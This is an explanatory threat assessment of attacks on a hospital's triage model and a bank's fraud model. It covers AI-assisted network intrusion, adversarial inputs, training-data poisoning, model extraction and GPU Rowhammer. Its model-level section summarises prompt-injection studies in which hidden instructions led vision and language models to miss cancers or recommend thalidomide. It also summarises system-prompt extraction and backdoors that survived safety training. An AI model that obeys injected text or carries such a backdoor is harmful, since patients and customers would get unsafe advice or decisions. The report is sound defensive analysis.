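
### AI is making intrusions cheaper

Finding a way through a network used to take a skilled person days. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best AI models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November 2025 estimate of every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures a task's length by how long an expert would take, and requires the model to succeed 80% of the time. Two newer models then exceeded the trend, but the test had only six tasks of eight hours or more, too few to measure their abilities precisely.

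In a separate AISI experiment that closely resembles the bank's problem, a model found a chain of five steps that let an ordinary user reach other users' workloads and data. Finding the chain cost less than £150 in model usage, and AISI judged that a routine review would probably have missed it.

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, which may be for a single run.

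AISI regards these results as a minimum, because bigger budgets or human help could improve them. But other conditions made the attack easier. The models ran without their usual safeguards, no security team was watching, and a router error let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The test is therefore weak evidence about a bank whose staff respond to alarms at any hour, and more relevant to a radiology network that nobody monitors at night. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh also noted that the test network may be more secure than many real ones.

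Criminals may not need access to OpenAI's restricted models for long. Haigh expects openly downloadable models to reach similar hacking ability during 2027.

AI could make Rowhammer easier too, but an attacker would still need a card with weak cells and a way to run code on it. AI helps attackers more with software flaws, because one exploit can work on every machine that runs the same version.

Defenders can use the same AI tools. UK government pilots have used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. After its break-in, Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job it says normally takes days.

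### Patches work only after someone installs them

Most of the software flaws described here had a fix available by the time they became public, and an operator could install it in days or less. No update can fix weak memory cells, though an update could close the driver flaws that GPUBreach used.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that organisations had tolerated some weaknesses for far too long and that attackers could now find and exploit them at scale, according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*. The centre now advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days.

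A flaw can have a high severity score without attackers using it. When NVIDIA disclosed the critical Triton flaw in August, OpenCVE listed the estimated chance of exploitation as below 1%, and the flaw was not on the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited. But an attacker can compare a patched program with the old version to find what changed, and AI models make that easier, so the estimate may not stay low for long.

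The bank itself can update Triton, vLLM and the container toolkit, though it has to find every copy. Data scientists often keep old container images because their experiments still run in them, and one forgotten image can bring back a flaw the bank thought it had fixed.

The hospital has less control because the vendor maintains the triage software and needs to test each update before it goes onto a medical device. If the vendor ships updates once a quarter, a known flaw could remain unpatched for three months, while an intruder with an AI model may need less than a day to exploit it. The hospital should ask how quickly the vendor can deliver an urgent fix, and whether the hospital can disconnect the workstation from the rest of the network in the meantime without stopping the flow of scans.

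## Assess attacks through the model's inputs and training data

Even if a hospital or bank installed every patch and bought graphics cards whose memory bits never flipped, an attacker could still alter its model's inputs, corrupt the training data, or copy the model by sending it queries. If it is a language model, the attacker could also hide instructions in a document it processes. Most of these attacks need some access that outsiders lack, but anyone with a stolen payment card can attempt a payment that the bank's fraud model will check.

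### How a small change forces an error

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the loss (its error) as small as possible. An attacker can leave the weights alone and adjust the input to make the loss as large as possible. If x is the input, y the correct answer, θ the weights and δ the change, the attacker looks for the δ that solves

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The bound ε limits the size of the change. For an image, it is often the most that any one pixel may change.

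Attackers usually search for δ with projected gradient descent, which *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes as repeating the step

new x = Π(x + η · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))).

The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising or lowering each input value would increase the loss. The attacker moves every value a small distance η in the direction that increases the loss, then applies the operation Π to bring the result back within the bound.

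Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 50,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability with the standard logistic function. Changing every pixel by 0.004, about 1/255 of the brightness range, in the direction that lowers the total can reduce it by 50,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 2. That is enough to lower the predicted probability of a collapsed lung from 88% to 50%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.009.

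### Altered chest X-rays

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues fooled a diabetes-related image model with changes that people could not see, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025). Their attacks worked whether or not they knew the model's weights. Ma and colleagues later found medical images easier to attack than ordinary photographs. They suggested that this is because fine detail in the images makes the loss more sensitive to small changes, and because networks designed for photographs are larger than the medical tasks need.

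*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) used an image generator to produce altered X-rays that remained clinically plausible, which shows that newer attacks don't have to look like faint noise. The paper warns that a vendor who tests only with gradient-based attacks may underestimate the risk. Adversarial training, which adds altered images with their correct labels to the training data, made the classifiers substantially more robust, and increasing the share of altered images improved robustness further.

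The experiments covered only a few disease classifiers, and the paper leaves structured scoring by radiologists to future work. That scoring matters because an edit could remove the visible signs of a disease, which would make the model's changed answer correct for the new image. The hospital can still ask whether its vendor has tested the triage model against both kinds of attack.

Either attack on the scan-triage model would require changing the image file after the X-ray machine produced it and before the model read it. The attacker would also need the vendor's model or a similar one to work on. Anyone with that much access to the image archive could simply delete the scan or swap two patients' images. If the change were invisible, the radiologist would still see the collapsed lung, but later than they should.

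### Payments and loan applications

A fraudster has far fewer values to change than the 50,000 pixels in the example, but doesn't need to hide the change from anyone. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, describe a card payment from the attacker's side as three groups of fields:

x = ⟨x_c, x_k, x_u⟩.

The attacker controls the fields x_c, such as the amount. They know the fields x_k, such as the card number, but cannot change them. They don't know the fields x_u, such as the card's previous payments. Banks also calculate fields from the history of the card and the terminal, so an attacker who changes the amount doesn't know exactly what the model will receive.

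Many attacks on image models send thousands of trial inputs before the real one. A fraudster has to use real payments as trials, and a declined payment can get the card blocked. However, investigators look at only a few suspicious payments, so a strange-looking purchase succeeds if the software accepts it.

Lunghi and colleagues built an attack that respects these limits. The attacking program reads the known fields, chooses values for the fields it controls and submits the payment. It scores one point if the payment goes through and none if the bank blocks it, then adjusts its choices. It has no access to the model's weights, the customer's history or a fraud score.

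The criminal's difficulty is deciding how many stolen cards to use to learn what the bank accepts. Suppose a criminal has 200 cards and makes one payment with each, and the bank accepts 30% of payments made by guessing. Guessing throughout gives about 60 successes. If the first 50 payments reveal a pattern that the bank accepts 80% of the time, the total rises to 135 (15 from the first 50 payments and 120 from the other 150).

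Lunghi and colleagues report that their attack worked on three datasets, real and synthetic, against two fraud-detection systems. They did not attack a live bank, and they assume the attacker knows how the bank prepares its data fields. Their setup is still closer to the card-fraud model's real situation than earlier studies in which criminals first infected the customer's device to read past payments.

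The fields in a loan application have to agree with each other. For example, the monthly instalment has to match the amount, interest rate and term. An ordinary gradient attack could break these rules and produce an application that no lender's form would accept. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) therefore tested attacks on a credit-scoring dataset with non-linear rules between fields, and on intensive-care records with 30 linear rules.

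*CaFA* (2025) learns such rules from the database and reports how often an altered record both obeys them and fools the model. Its attack achieved this more often than earlier attacks across three datasets, with less effort from the attacker. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) measures how badly a record breaks six rules in credit-scoring data by summing the squared violations. Its attack fooled the network as well as existing methods did, while breaking the rules far less.

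Rules about how fields relate to each other therefore don't protect a credit model by themselves. But gradient-based attacks require the model's weights or a good copy of the model, which a loan applicant wouldn't normally have, so the attacks' success rates are more useful for comparing two models than for predicting how many dishonest applicants will get a loan.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can add examples to the training data can train the model to make mistakes. Training reduces the average loss over all examples, including false ones, so the weights shift to fit the false ones too. The mistakes may be general or may appear only when an input contains a trigger, as with the backdoors researchers have planted by flipping bits.

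In a test of medical language models published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a widely used training dataset, by replacing a small part of it with AI-written medical misinformation. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, poisoning 0.001% of the data increased harmful completions by 4.8% when the team used adversarial prompts. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

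In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, or about 1,000 short articles. NYU Langone, where the team's leader works, explains that an attacker could hide fake articles in a web page's invisible code and wait for a crawler to collect them. The institution names GPT-4 and Llama 2 as targets, but an attack simulated on The Pile does not show that anyone could poison those products.

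The team also built a checker that compares a model's statements with a database of medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful outputs, and 81.3% of its alarms were correct. In ordinary use, where harmful outputs should be rarer than in the test, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

Medical exam questions can also miss this kind of damage. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, note that poisoned models still score about as well as clean ones on medical benchmarks. Early benchmarks such as MedQA, a set of exam questions, mainly test recall of facts. Goh and colleagues expect a planted error to show up more readily when a model has to reason through a complex case.

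Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 security studies in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough to compromise a model, with success rates typically 60% or more. They argue that success depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the training data, so a bigger dataset gives no protection. This is most plausible for triggers, because nothing else in the training data contradicts a pattern that appears only in the poisoned examples, whereas a false claim about a common drug would be contradicted by many true ones.

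The radiology example is 250 poisoned images in a set of a million. Radiology technicians, data analysts and research coordinators are among those who could add them, because they can add training data as part of their jobs. The scenario is hypothetical, and so is the estimate that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to notice. The hospital in this report doesn't train the triage model, so it depends on how well the vendor checks the images it collects from elsewhere.

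Retraining may not remove a backdoor. Goh and colleagues cite research by the AI company Anthropic in which planted behaviour survived the main kinds of safety training. A hospital that downloads an open model and trains it further on its own notes could therefore leave an existing backdoor in place.

The bank may also face poisoning from outside. It learns about much of its fraud from customers' disputes, so a criminal could make unusual payments on cards they control and never dispute them. The next version of the fraud model would learn to treat that pattern as genuine. If the range of 100 to 500 samples applied to payments, the attack would take only a few hundred small purchases. But none of these poisoning experiments tested a card-fraud model, and a bank handles so many honest payments that a few hundred poisoned ones might make no difference.

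### Copying a model by asking it questions

A simple scoring model might multiply n fields by their weights, add the products and a constant, and return the exact total. It contains n + 1 unknown numbers, so an attacker can work them out with n + 1 well-chosen queries. For a deep network, an attacker more often collects many inputs and outputs and trains a substitute on them. The substitute won't have the same weights, but it may behave similarly enough for the attacker to test altered inputs in private.

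How quickly this works depends on what the service returns. An exact score reveals much more than an approval or refusal, which gives at most one bit of information. Someone who can only make card payments would therefore learn slowly and lose cards in the process. Lunghi and colleagues point out that training a substitute model on past payments is also hard, because outsiders can rarely get labelled fraud data. A contractor who can send requests straight to the bank's inference server has a much easier job, particularly if the server returns raw scores and nobody limits the number of requests.

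Goh and colleagues warn that attackers can partly reconstruct a private healthcare model by querying it, but they give no success rate with that warning. Theft by query remains a plausible risk for both deployments, but there is no good estimate of its size. This method is also slower and less exact than stealing the weights from the card's memory.

Queries may also reveal information about the training data. Models often assign higher confidence scores to records they were trained on, so an unusually high score can suggest that a particular person's record was in the training set. If the records came from a specialist clinic, a person's presence in the set could be enough to disclose their diagnosis.

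Language models can also leak information given to them during use. Goh and colleagues describe an attack that used instructions on a web page to extract a user's earlier conversations. In another attack, a series of persuasive messages raised the average success rate for extracting hidden system instructions from 17.7% to 86.2% across ten models, so those instructions should not contain passwords or patient details.

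### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it is working on as one stream of text, and can follow part of a document as if it were an instruction. Exploiting this is called prompt injection. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the attacker needs no access to the user's conversation and only has to place text in a web page, email, document or database record that the model will read. In a hospital, the text could arrive in a clinical note from another clinic.

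A malicious instruction could also be placed in an image. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) collected images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including liver scans, endoscopy pictures and microscope slides. They asked four models to describe the images, with and without an added instruction to call the organ healthy. Some instructions were too small or faint for a person to notice easily.

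| Model | Cancers missed without the instruction | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The models performed poorly even before the attack, given that all the lesions were highly suspicious. Faint text worked about as well as clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but much less well on the two Claude models. Telling the model to behave ethically cut the attack success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but didn't help the other three. Outside clinics often send images on a disc or through a server, so an altered image could reach a hospital without anyone breaking into its systems.

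All four models date from 2024. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer ones on 100 video clips of operations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, at 80%, but false text shown throughout the clip reduced its accuracy to 50%. When the team disguised the text as device information in ten clips of bleeding, Gemini 2.5 Pro still recognised 93% of the cases, while OpenAI's o4-mini-high fell from 80% to 50%. With only ten clips, one changed answer makes a large difference. The attacker would also have to get between the endoscopy equipment and the model.

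Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations with patients, half with an injected instruction. Some instructions cited invented studies or guidelines. The attacks produced unsafe advice in 102 of 108 conversations, compared with 4 of 108 without an attack. In 75 cases, the unsafe advice was still there two turns later. The paper's breakdown by level of harm doesn't match its list of scenarios, so the total is more reliable than the 91.7% it reports for the most dangerous advice.

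Those conversations used small, cheap models. In October 2025, the team asked three leading models for help with nausea in pregnancy. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four. Malicious code in the patient's browser added the instruction before the message reached the model. An attacker who controlled the browser could also change the displayed answer directly, so the result is better evidence of how models respond to injected text than of how easily an attacker could deliver it.

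Retrieved documents are the more realistic route for an attack. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) tests this route and direct instructions on 13 models, using 9,697 clinical items, of which 1,226 contain attacks. It grades the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. Instructions in retrieved documents led to a larger share of moderate failures than instructions in the user's question, and defences that reduced the overall number of failures did not always reduce the severe ones. A hospital buying a filter should ask whether it reduced severe failures or only the total.

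The measured rates should be read with some caution. In every document attack tested, the model had already received the attacker's document, but in practice the search system might not select it. Another language model graded the answers, and 27% of its grades were in an unusable format. The main results count all of the answers with unusable grades as unsafe.

Attackers could also use hidden text for commercial gain. In *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), the injected instruction is for the model to favour two particular drugs and present the choice as neutral clinical judgement. A doctor would have little reason to question the recommendation if the drug were a reasonable choice.

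According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, hidden instructions are often a more pressing threat than poisoned training data for tools that look up documents or take actions. That seems right, because the attacker can act after the tool is in use, without influencing its training. The exact success rates in the tests by Clusmann, Zhang and both Lee teams are already dated, since the newest models tested are from 2025, so a hospital would have to test the model it plans to use.

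Neither of the invented deployments treats text as instructions. The triage model processes words in the corner of a chest X-ray as pixels, and the fraud model returns a score for a set of fields. Instructions planted in text would become a risk if the hospital added a tool that summarised referral letters, or if the bank gave its fraud investigators an assistant that read payment references, which fraudsters can write.

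### How these attacks differ from a flipped weight

An altered X-ray affects only one patient, but a changed weight or a poisoned model stays in use and can affect every later scan.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Cases affected | Does the running model match the approved copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered input | Control over a scan or some payment fields | One per altered input | Yes |
| Hidden instruction | A way to place text where the model will read it | Every answer that uses the text | Yes |
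| Poisoned training data | A way to add training examples | Possibly all, or only those with a trigger | Yes |
| Extraction by queries | Many answers from the model | None directly | Yes |
| Flipped weight | Code running on the card | Possibly all, until the weights are reloaded | No |

If a bit flip changes a weight on the hospital's card, restarting the service reloads the original weight from the disk. Restarting a poisoned model reloads the same fault, and comparing it with the approved file shows no difference because the approved file is poisoned too. The vendor would have to find the bad examples and retrain the model without them, or go back to a version trained before those examples entered the data.

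Someone who can rewrite weights directly can get a similar result without touching the training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* inserted false medical facts by changing 1.1% of a language model's weights, while preserving its performance on other biomedical tasks. In a model with 7 billion weights, that would be 77 million changes, far more than an attacker could make one bit flip at a time. An attacker with control of the card's whole memory could write them all. Comparing the weights with the approved copy would reveal these changes, but not the same edit made before the hospital approved the model.

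## Rank the threats for a hospital and for a bank

A hospital with one triage workstation can rank memory attacks near the bottom, well below stolen passwords and unpatched software. A bank whose staff share graphics cards has more reason to worry, because anyone who can run a job on them already has the access that a hospital intruder must first gain. Both rankings depend on a few assumptions that each organisation can check.

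### Seven ways to compare attacks

Access matters most, because an attacker who cannot reach the target cannot do anything else. Skill and time limit how many people could carry out the attack. Precision is how closely the attacker can control the result, from a useless model to one chosen wrong answer. The harm grows with the number of cases affected and the time before anyone notices. A restart undoes only some of the attacker's changes, while a patch removes the weakness itself.

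| | Memory-hardware | Software or system-level | Model-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access needed** | Code running on a machine with weak memory | A password, a network path to a flawed service, or a file that someone loads | Control of an input or some training data, or many queries |
| **Skill and time** | High skill; minutes to days of preparation | Little with a stolen password; more for an unknown flaw | Little for a hidden instruction; many stolen cards to probe a fraud model |
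| **Precision** | Poor for a flipped weight; complete after a page-table takeover | Complete with administrator rights | Aimed at chosen cases, but may fail |
| **Cases affected** | All later predictions, or everything on the machine | Everything the account or server can reach | One per altered input; possibly all for a poisoned model |
| **Chance of detection** | Crashes are visible but resemble faulty hardware | Logs help, though a stolen account looks legitimate | Low, because nothing malfunctions |
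| **After a restart** | A flipped weight is gone; changes made as root remain | Altered files and new accounts remain | Poisoning remains; altered inputs must be sent again |
| **Patch** | None for weak cells; updates can fix driver flaws | Usually, but not for stolen passwords | None; the developer must retrain or add filters |

The memory column covers two attacks with very different consequences. Once an attacker has gained root by flipping a bit in a page table, the bank or hospital faces an ordinary system-level intrusion, and the altered files may contain no evidence that it began with a memory attack.

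The estimates below multiply the chances of the separate steps in an attack. Scoring each row and adding the scores would be misleading, because an attack that requires access nobody has is harmless, however precise it is.

### The hospital: an intruder rarely needs the memory

This example uses invented numbers and starts with 1,000 break-ins in which an intruder gets code running on a triage workstation like the hospital's.

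- In 900 of them, the intruder has taken over a support engineer's account and already has administrator rights.
- In the other 100, the intruder has only a restricted account. Seventy of these intruders find an ordinary software flaw that makes them administrators.
- The remaining 30 would gain something new from a memory attack, and one in ten of them has the skill to carry it out.

A memory attack therefore makes a difference in 3 break-ins out of 1,000. This share does not depend on how often break-ins happen, so the hospital can rank the two routes without knowing that rate.

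The 970 intruders with administrator rights can replace the model file or raise the threshold for flagging a scan. They don't even need to understand the model. Sadi, Talukder and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, describe malware that adds the same faint pattern to every image. If f(x) is the model's answer for an image x, the attacker uses a pattern v for which

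f(x + v) ≠ f(x)

for most images. The attacker only has to know what kind of task the model does, because a pattern built to fool one image model often fools others. The malware adds the pattern inside the machine, just before the model's first layer, so a check on incoming images would miss it.

Sadi and colleagues tested this on a simulated AI chip. They argued that bit-flip attacks are harder to carry out because the attacker has to know the model's structure and weights. The GPUHammer attack has since weakened that argument. It ruined FP16 models without the attacker knowing any of their weights, though the attacker could not choose which errors the models made.

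Ordinary intrusions also rank above memory attacks because their harm can last longer. Suppose the hospital takes 100 chest X-rays a day, of which two show a collapsed lung, and restarts the workstation every Sunday. A flipped weight that stopped the model from flagging anything would affect at most 14 of these patients before the restart reloaded the correct weight. If an intruder replaced the model file with one that flagged nothing, and nobody noticed for six weeks, 84 patients would not be moved to the front of the queue.

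This ranking depends mainly on the 900 of 1,000 intruders who start with administrator rights. Suppose the vendor locks down the workstation so that only 100 do, prompt patching means that only 90 of the other 900 find a software flaw, and published exploit code lets half of the remaining 810 attack the memory. Then 405 intruders depend on a memory attack and 190 don't need one, which reverses the order. A workstation like this should suffer far fewer break-ins, but memory can become the weakest remaining part of a well-kept machine.

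The hospital should also check whether anyone can browse the web on the workstation, because a malicious web page could attack the computer's main memory without a password. In 2025, researchers built a JavaScript version of Rowhammer that works on current DDR4 computers, according to a talk summary from the CCC, a German hackers' association.

Model-level attacks rank second for the hospital, though this ranking is less certain. An attacker needs access to the image archive to alter an X-ray, so the separate risk is poisoned training data, which would affect every hospital that uses the product. Nobody has reported poisoning in a triage product, and it would rank below memory attacks if the vendor could show where all its training images came from and who had checked them.

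### The bank: a colleague already has the access

The bank's contractors and data scientists can already run code on the cards, so the ranking depends on how often one of them could escape a container through a software flaw, and how often only a memory attack would work.

The numbers in this example are invented too. Sixty people can start jobs on the cluster, and each account has a 1 in 500 chance per year of being stolen or of its owner turning dishonest. That gives an average of 60/500 = 0.12 malicious co-tenants a year, or about one every eight years.

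Suppose the cluster has a known but unpatched flaw 20% of the time, and half of the malicious co-tenants could exploit it:

0.12 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.012 takeovers a year.

An attacker would turn to the memory only in the other 80% of cases. If half of the machines have cards whose bits flip, and one attacker in ten has the skill,

0.12 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0048 takeovers a year,

or about one every 208 years. Memory attacks add 40% to the danger from co-tenants, compared with 0.3% at the hospital. The bank's two routes lead to the same place, because either can give root on the machine.

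Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that an outsider reaches the fraud system with a stolen password or through a flaw in the serving software, and that a takeover by any route costs $5 million. Criminals also probe the fraud model with stolen cards. In the example with 200 cards, criminals who learned what the bank accepts made 75 more successful payments than they would have by guessing. At $150 a payment, that is $11,250 per campaign, and the bank faces 20 campaigns a year.

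| Route (all numbers invented) | Successes a year | Loss each time | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters probing the model | 20 | $11,250 | $225,000 |
| Outsider using software or a password | 0.03 | $5 million | $150,000 |
| Co-tenant using a software flaw | 0.012 | $5 million | $60,000 |
| Co-tenant using a memory attack | 0.0048 | $5 million | $24,000 |

Model-level attacks rank just above the two software routes, which together cost $210,000. The lead is too small to mean much, because software would rank first if a takeover cost $5.4 million. Memory attacks would overtake probing the model only if a takeover cost more than about $47 million, which could happen if the machine also held customer records.

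The last two rows would swap places if the bank patched its cluster quickly enough that a co-tenant had a usable flaw less than about 9% of the time, or 33 days a year. A memory attack would then be the more likely way for a co-tenant to take over. Good patching lowers the total danger, but memory attacks then make up a larger share of what remains.

The assumption about attackers' skill is the most likely to change. If half of the malicious co-tenants could use the published GPUBreach code, memory takeovers would rise to 0.024 a year, twice the figure for software flaws.

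With ECC on, GPUThor needed four days of preparation and sole use of the card. If those requirements made success ten times less likely, the average loss from memory attacks would fall to $2,400 a year.

### Nobody has reported a victim

One reason to doubt the practical danger is that no victim is known. Sims wrote in 2026 that nobody had reported a Rowhammer attack in the wild, and Root, at Kaspersky, called this kind of attack largely theoretical.

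The lack of reported criminal Rowhammer attacks on graphics cards means little so far, because researchers published the first such attack only in 2025. Such a lack matters more for main memory, where researchers described Rowhammer in 2014 and used it to gain control of an operating system in 2015, so criminals have had more than a decade to try it.

The lack of reported attacks is evidence that none have happened only to the extent that victims would recognise one. Suppose victims recognise and report one attack in ten (an invented figure). The chance of no reports would then be 0.9¹⁰ = 35% after ten attacks and about 0.5% after 50. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence against widespread use, but it is compatible with attacks on a handful of carefully chosen victims.

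The chance that a hospital would recognise a memory attack may well be low. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) studied the error logs of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. In May 2022, during Delta's test period, one memory fault continued for 17 days and produced more than a million log entries before anyone dealt with it. The fault was accidental, but if specialists can overlook a fault that produces so many log entries, a hospital could overlook one that produces fewer.

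A successful attack may leave even less evidence. The card does not record flipped bits when ECC is off. If ECC is on, an administrator who returns a card that looks defective also sends away the evidence. If an attacker gained root access and then stole data with ordinary tools, investigators would probably look for a stolen password or a software flaw.

Capable attackers may also find these techniques before they are published. Kaspersky's *Triple hammer time for video memory* (2026) reports that the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams independently solved the same problem in slightly different ways. A well-funded intelligence service could presumably do the same and publish nothing. But both teams built on the 2025 attack, and their similar results don't show that a third group exists.

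### The attacks depend on particular chips

Laboratory results may overstate how widely Rowhammer works. Blacksmith flipped bits in all 40 of the DDR4 memory modules tested, but Rowhammer researchers usually work with few machines and adjust their tools by hand until they work.

Heckel, Sayadi and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPPYRAM*, measured what happens without that help. They gave out thousands of USB drives at conferences and online, and volunteers started their own computers from them. The software on the drive automatically ran up to five tools that try to work out which addresses lie in the same memory bank, then up to seven hammering tools. Between December 2024 and June 2025, the volunteers sent in 1,006 sets of results from 822 computers.

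| Stage or type of memory | Results that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Worked out the memory layout | 453 of 1,006 (45%) |
| Flipped at least one bit | 126 of 1,006 (12.5%) |
| Flipped a bit in DDR3 | 82 of 302 (27%) |
| Flipped a bit in DDR4 | 44 of 502 (8.8%) |
| Flipped a bit in DDR5 | 0 of 83 |

Experts could make all 40 modules fail, but an attack worked unaided on strangers' machines in 8.8% of DDR4 results. The second figure matters more to a criminal who wants thousands of victims, and who would do better with a software flaw.

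Heckel and colleagues regard 12.5% as a low estimate, for good reasons. Longer tests were more likely to flip a bit, with flips in 4.7% of the three-hour runs, 10.6% of the eight-hour runs and 30.7% of the 60-hour runs. Test length may not explain all of that increase, because the 60-hour group included many similar computers in the team's own teaching rooms. The software also lacked ZenHammer, the tool that works best on AMD processors and had already flipped bits in DDR5, so the DDR5 result is weak evidence that this memory is safe.

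In another way, the figure overstates an attacker's chances. Every tool that worked on DDR4 needed unusually large memory pages, which an ordinary account can't normally get. The team flipped bits but did not try to take over any machine, and they say that turning their software into a real attack would take serious engineering effort. They still call 12.5% enough to make Rowhammer a practical route for attackers. The study supports a weaker conclusion, that enough machines have vulnerable memory to justify an attacker's work on the missing steps.

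None of these results covers graphics memory, where hardware variety protects defenders less. A home computer can combine almost any processor with almost any memory module, but a graphics card's memory is fixed to the board, so an attack prepared on one RTX A6000 is more likely to work on another. Hu and colleagues found that nearly all the A6000s in their survey were vulnerable. If the bank owns A6000s, the fact that most computers resisted an automated test does not make those cards safer.

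The bank can rank the threat lower for newer cards, including those with GDDR7 memory. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers tested GDDR7 cards and could not compromise them. But a new attack method can overturn such results. *ρHammer* (2025) reports tests on four generations of Intel processors. On the two newer ones, existing tools flipped no bits in the main comparison, while the new method flipped about 1,000 and 2,300 a minute. On the two older ones, the new method was 47 and 112 times as fast as the existing tools.

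### Isolation, patches and traces

Andrew Kwong, one of the GDDRHammer researchers, calls Rowhammer on graphics cards a serious threat that can bring "complete compromise of the machine" (quoted by Schneier). The strongest support for this view is that Rowhammer attacks cross boundaries that software relies on. *Preventing Rowhammer Exploits via Low-Cost Domain-Aware Memory Allocation* (2024) lists earlier attacks on main memory that worked from one virtual machine to another, from programs without special rights, over a network and from malicious websites.

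This matters a great deal at the bank, where only page tables and containers separate a contractor from the fraud model. Most intruders on the hospital workstation would start as administrators, with no boundary left to cross, so it matters much less there. Attackers can also use software flaws to cross these boundaries, but once an update has fixed a flaw, as with the container escape that Wiz found, the bank can rely on its containers again.

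Memory attacks seem different from software and model-level attacks because nobody can patch a chip. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes a newer defence, Per-Row Activation Counting, which counts the activations of every row, so identifying the rows under attack takes no guesswork. Current DDR5 computers don't support it and rely instead on ECC and improved forms of TRR, which make bit flips less likely but still possible.

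Updates can still help in some cases. Arghire, in SecurityWeek, reports that AMD released BIOS updates for desktop and laptop machines to address CVE-2025-6202, the identifier for the DDR5 attack Phoenix. Other threats also lack patches. No update cancels a stolen password or removes a false example from a trained model, and organisations manage those risks in other ways.

The claim that memory attacks leave few traces is about half right. According to Lin and colleagues, the card's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and then almost stops rising. The card replaces a damaged row only after it detects an error, so silent corruption doesn't trigger a replacement. But an administrator can notice long hammering, a full memory and a card that needs a reset, even if the cause is unclear.

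Better methods raised the bit-flip rate reported for the A6000 GPU about 7,000-fold in a year, and this rapid improvement is the strongest argument against doubting the threat.

Another rise of that size is unlikely on the same cards. Much of the last rise came from adapting Blacksmith's uneven hammering, and the A5000's flip rate is already about two thirds of the highest DDR4 figure. The danger is more likely to spread to cards that now seem safe. *HammerSim* (2026) also notes that as manufacturers pack memory cells more tightly, fewer activations are needed to flip a bit.

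As doubters argue, attackers have easier routes than memory-hardware attacks. This is enough to rank memory-hardware attacks below those routes for the hospital, but for the bank the ranking holds only while the easier routes remain open.

### Memory errors without an attacker

Memory cells also fail by accident, through ageing, manufacturing defects or stray radiation. A weight changed this way does the same damage as one changed by an attacker. *HammerSim* notes that ordinary programs have accidentally caused Rowhammer flips in main memory.

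Cui and colleagues counted 32 double-bit errors in 855 days of records from Delta's 848 NVIDIA Ampere graphics cards, or one error for every 62 years of running a single card. GPUThor caused about one an hour on an A6000, roughly 500,000 times that rate.

All 32 errors came from six cards, which the average does not show. Most occurred during the test period, and the staff probably replaced the faulty cards afterwards. Faulty cards have several such errors, and a healthy card may never have one. A burst of uncorrectable errors on one card could therefore mean either a defect or an attack. If the errors began when a particular user's jobs ran, replacing the card does not rule out an attack.

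Suppose the bank owns 40 cards, another invented number. Six faulty cards among 848 over 855 days is a rate of about 0.3% of cards a year. At that rate, the bank has about an 11% chance of seeing at least one new faulty card each year, compared with about a 0.5% chance of a memory takeover in the invented example above. The bank's engineers should therefore normally suspect a defect before an attack, provided they also check what was running at the time.

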